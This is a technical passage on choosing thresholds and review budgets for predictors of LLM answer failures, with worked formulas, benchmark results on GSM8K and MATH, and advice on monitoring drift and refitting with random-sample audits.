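If the scores are calibrated probabilities, the costs of the two kinds of mistake determine the threshold. Let $c_m$ be the cost of a missed failure and $c_a$ the cost of a false alarm. For an output with failure probability $p$, the expected cost is $p\,c_m$ without a flag and $(1-p)\,c_a$ with one, assuming that a check always catches the failure. Flagging is cheaper when

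$$p > \frac{c_a}{c_a + c_m}$$

With costs of 500 for a missed failure and 10 for a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.02. If the scores aren't calibrated, the builder can choose the threshold with the lowest total cost on labelled cases. These cases shouldn't also be used for the final test, because the estimated cost would then be too low.

Often there is no agreed cost, only a fixed number of outputs that people have time to review. Let $\pi$ be the base rate, $b$ the share of outputs reviewed and $R$ the share of failures that the review catches. Gulati and Wunder show that the failure rate among the outputs nobody reviews is then

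$$\rho = \pi\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

The numerator is the share of outputs that are missed failures, and the denominator is the share that nobody reviews. Gemma 3 12B got 80 of 1,319 GSM8K problems wrong, a base rate of 6.1%. Reviewing 5% means checking 66 answers:

| Order of review | Failures caught | Failure rate among unreviewed answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4 (expected) | 6.1% |
| Probability of "yes" | 21 | 4.7% |
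| Probe on attention heads | 39 | 3.3% |
| Perfect order | 66 | 1.1% |

For the probe, the formula gives $0.061 \times 0.513 / 0.95 = 3.3\%$. Part of the gain may come from training on thousands of labelled answers, so Gulati and Wunder suggest that a fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on the probability of "yes" and other output-based signals.

AUROC can point to the wrong signal for a fixed budget. They also prove that

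$$\int_0^1 R(b)\,db = \frac{\pi}{2} + (1-\pi)\,\text{AUROC}$$

so AUROC gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the probe had a slightly lower AUROC than the probability of "yes", 0.858 compared with 0.873. Yet with a 5% review it caught 40% of the failures, compared with 31%. The advantage depends on the budget as well. With a 20% review, there was no clear difference between the two for Qwen2.5 or Gemma 3 on GSM8K. The builder should therefore fix the budget before comparing signals.

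A low $R$ can mean that the review budget is small compared with the number of failures, since $R$ can't exceed $b/\pi$. Llama 3.1 8B got 49.4% of its MATH answers wrong, so reviewing 5% of them can catch at most 10.1% of the failures. The probe caught 10.1%, so almost every answer it flagged was wrong.

If a system responds to an alarm by sampling more answers and taking a majority vote, it should flag the answers that more samples would fix, which aren't always the ones most likely to be wrong. For Llama on GSM8K, voting over five new answers to every problem corrected 120 errors but made 28 right answers wrong, raising accuracy by 7.0 points. Resampling a random 10% of problems would raise it by 0.7 points. Resampling the 10% with the lowest reliability scores from the probe raised it by 2.9 points, about 40% of the full gain for a tenth of the extra sampling. The probe beat the probability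 of "yes" by 1.22 points here, but the two were level for Gemma 3, where there was much less for extra sampling to correct.

### When to refit, and how decay shows

A predictor that reads activations, attention heads or sparse features has to be refitted on new labelled outputs for each new base model. The results from GSM8K and MATH suggest doing the same when the task, numerical precision or answer length changes. Gulati and Wunder recommend using the probability of "yes" until enough labels are available, since it usually did better than a transferred probe.

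A change in the base rate alone doesn't require a new fit. If the signals are distributed as before among failures and among successes, the ranking of the outputs stays valid and only the probabilities need adjusting. With an old base rate $\pi$ and a new one $\pi'$, the adjusted score $g'$ satisfies

$$\frac{g'}{1-g'} = \frac{g}{1-g}\cdot\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

If the base rate rises from 6% to 12%, correcting for the change raises a score of 0.10 to 0.19. This correction is wrong if the new failures are of a different type, for example if more of them depend on the image.

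The earliest signs of a change can be seen without labels. At a fixed threshold, the share of flagged outputs may drift, or a signal's distribution may move away from its values in the training data. Either shift can be harmless, and a predictor can also get worse without one. How often a model's answers agree gives a rough estimate of the base rate. Bottman and colleagues predicted a held-out model's accuracy from how often its direct and two-step answers agreed. The average error was 3.0 points, but the largest was 13.1, so such an estimate can't reliably detect a rise in the base rate from 6% to 12%.

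Reviewers also label the flagged outputs, but these labels can be misleading when used alone. In the Gemma 3 example, suppose the threshold stays fixed and the base rate doubles, while the signals keep their distributions within each class. The failure rate among unreviewed answers then rises from 3.3% to 6.7%, and reviewers have to check 7.8% of all answers instead of 5%. The share of alarms that are correct also rises, from 59% to 76%, so someone looking only at the alarms could think the predictor had improved. If the predictor also got worse, that share could stay at 59%, and they would notice neither change.

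The remedy is to have people also check a random sample of unflagged outputs. A sample of 500 is enough to estimate a 3.3% failure rate to within about 1.6 percentage points, and so to notice if the rate doubles. Refitting the predictor also requires this sample, because training only on flagged outputs would leave out the failures that the previous version missed.
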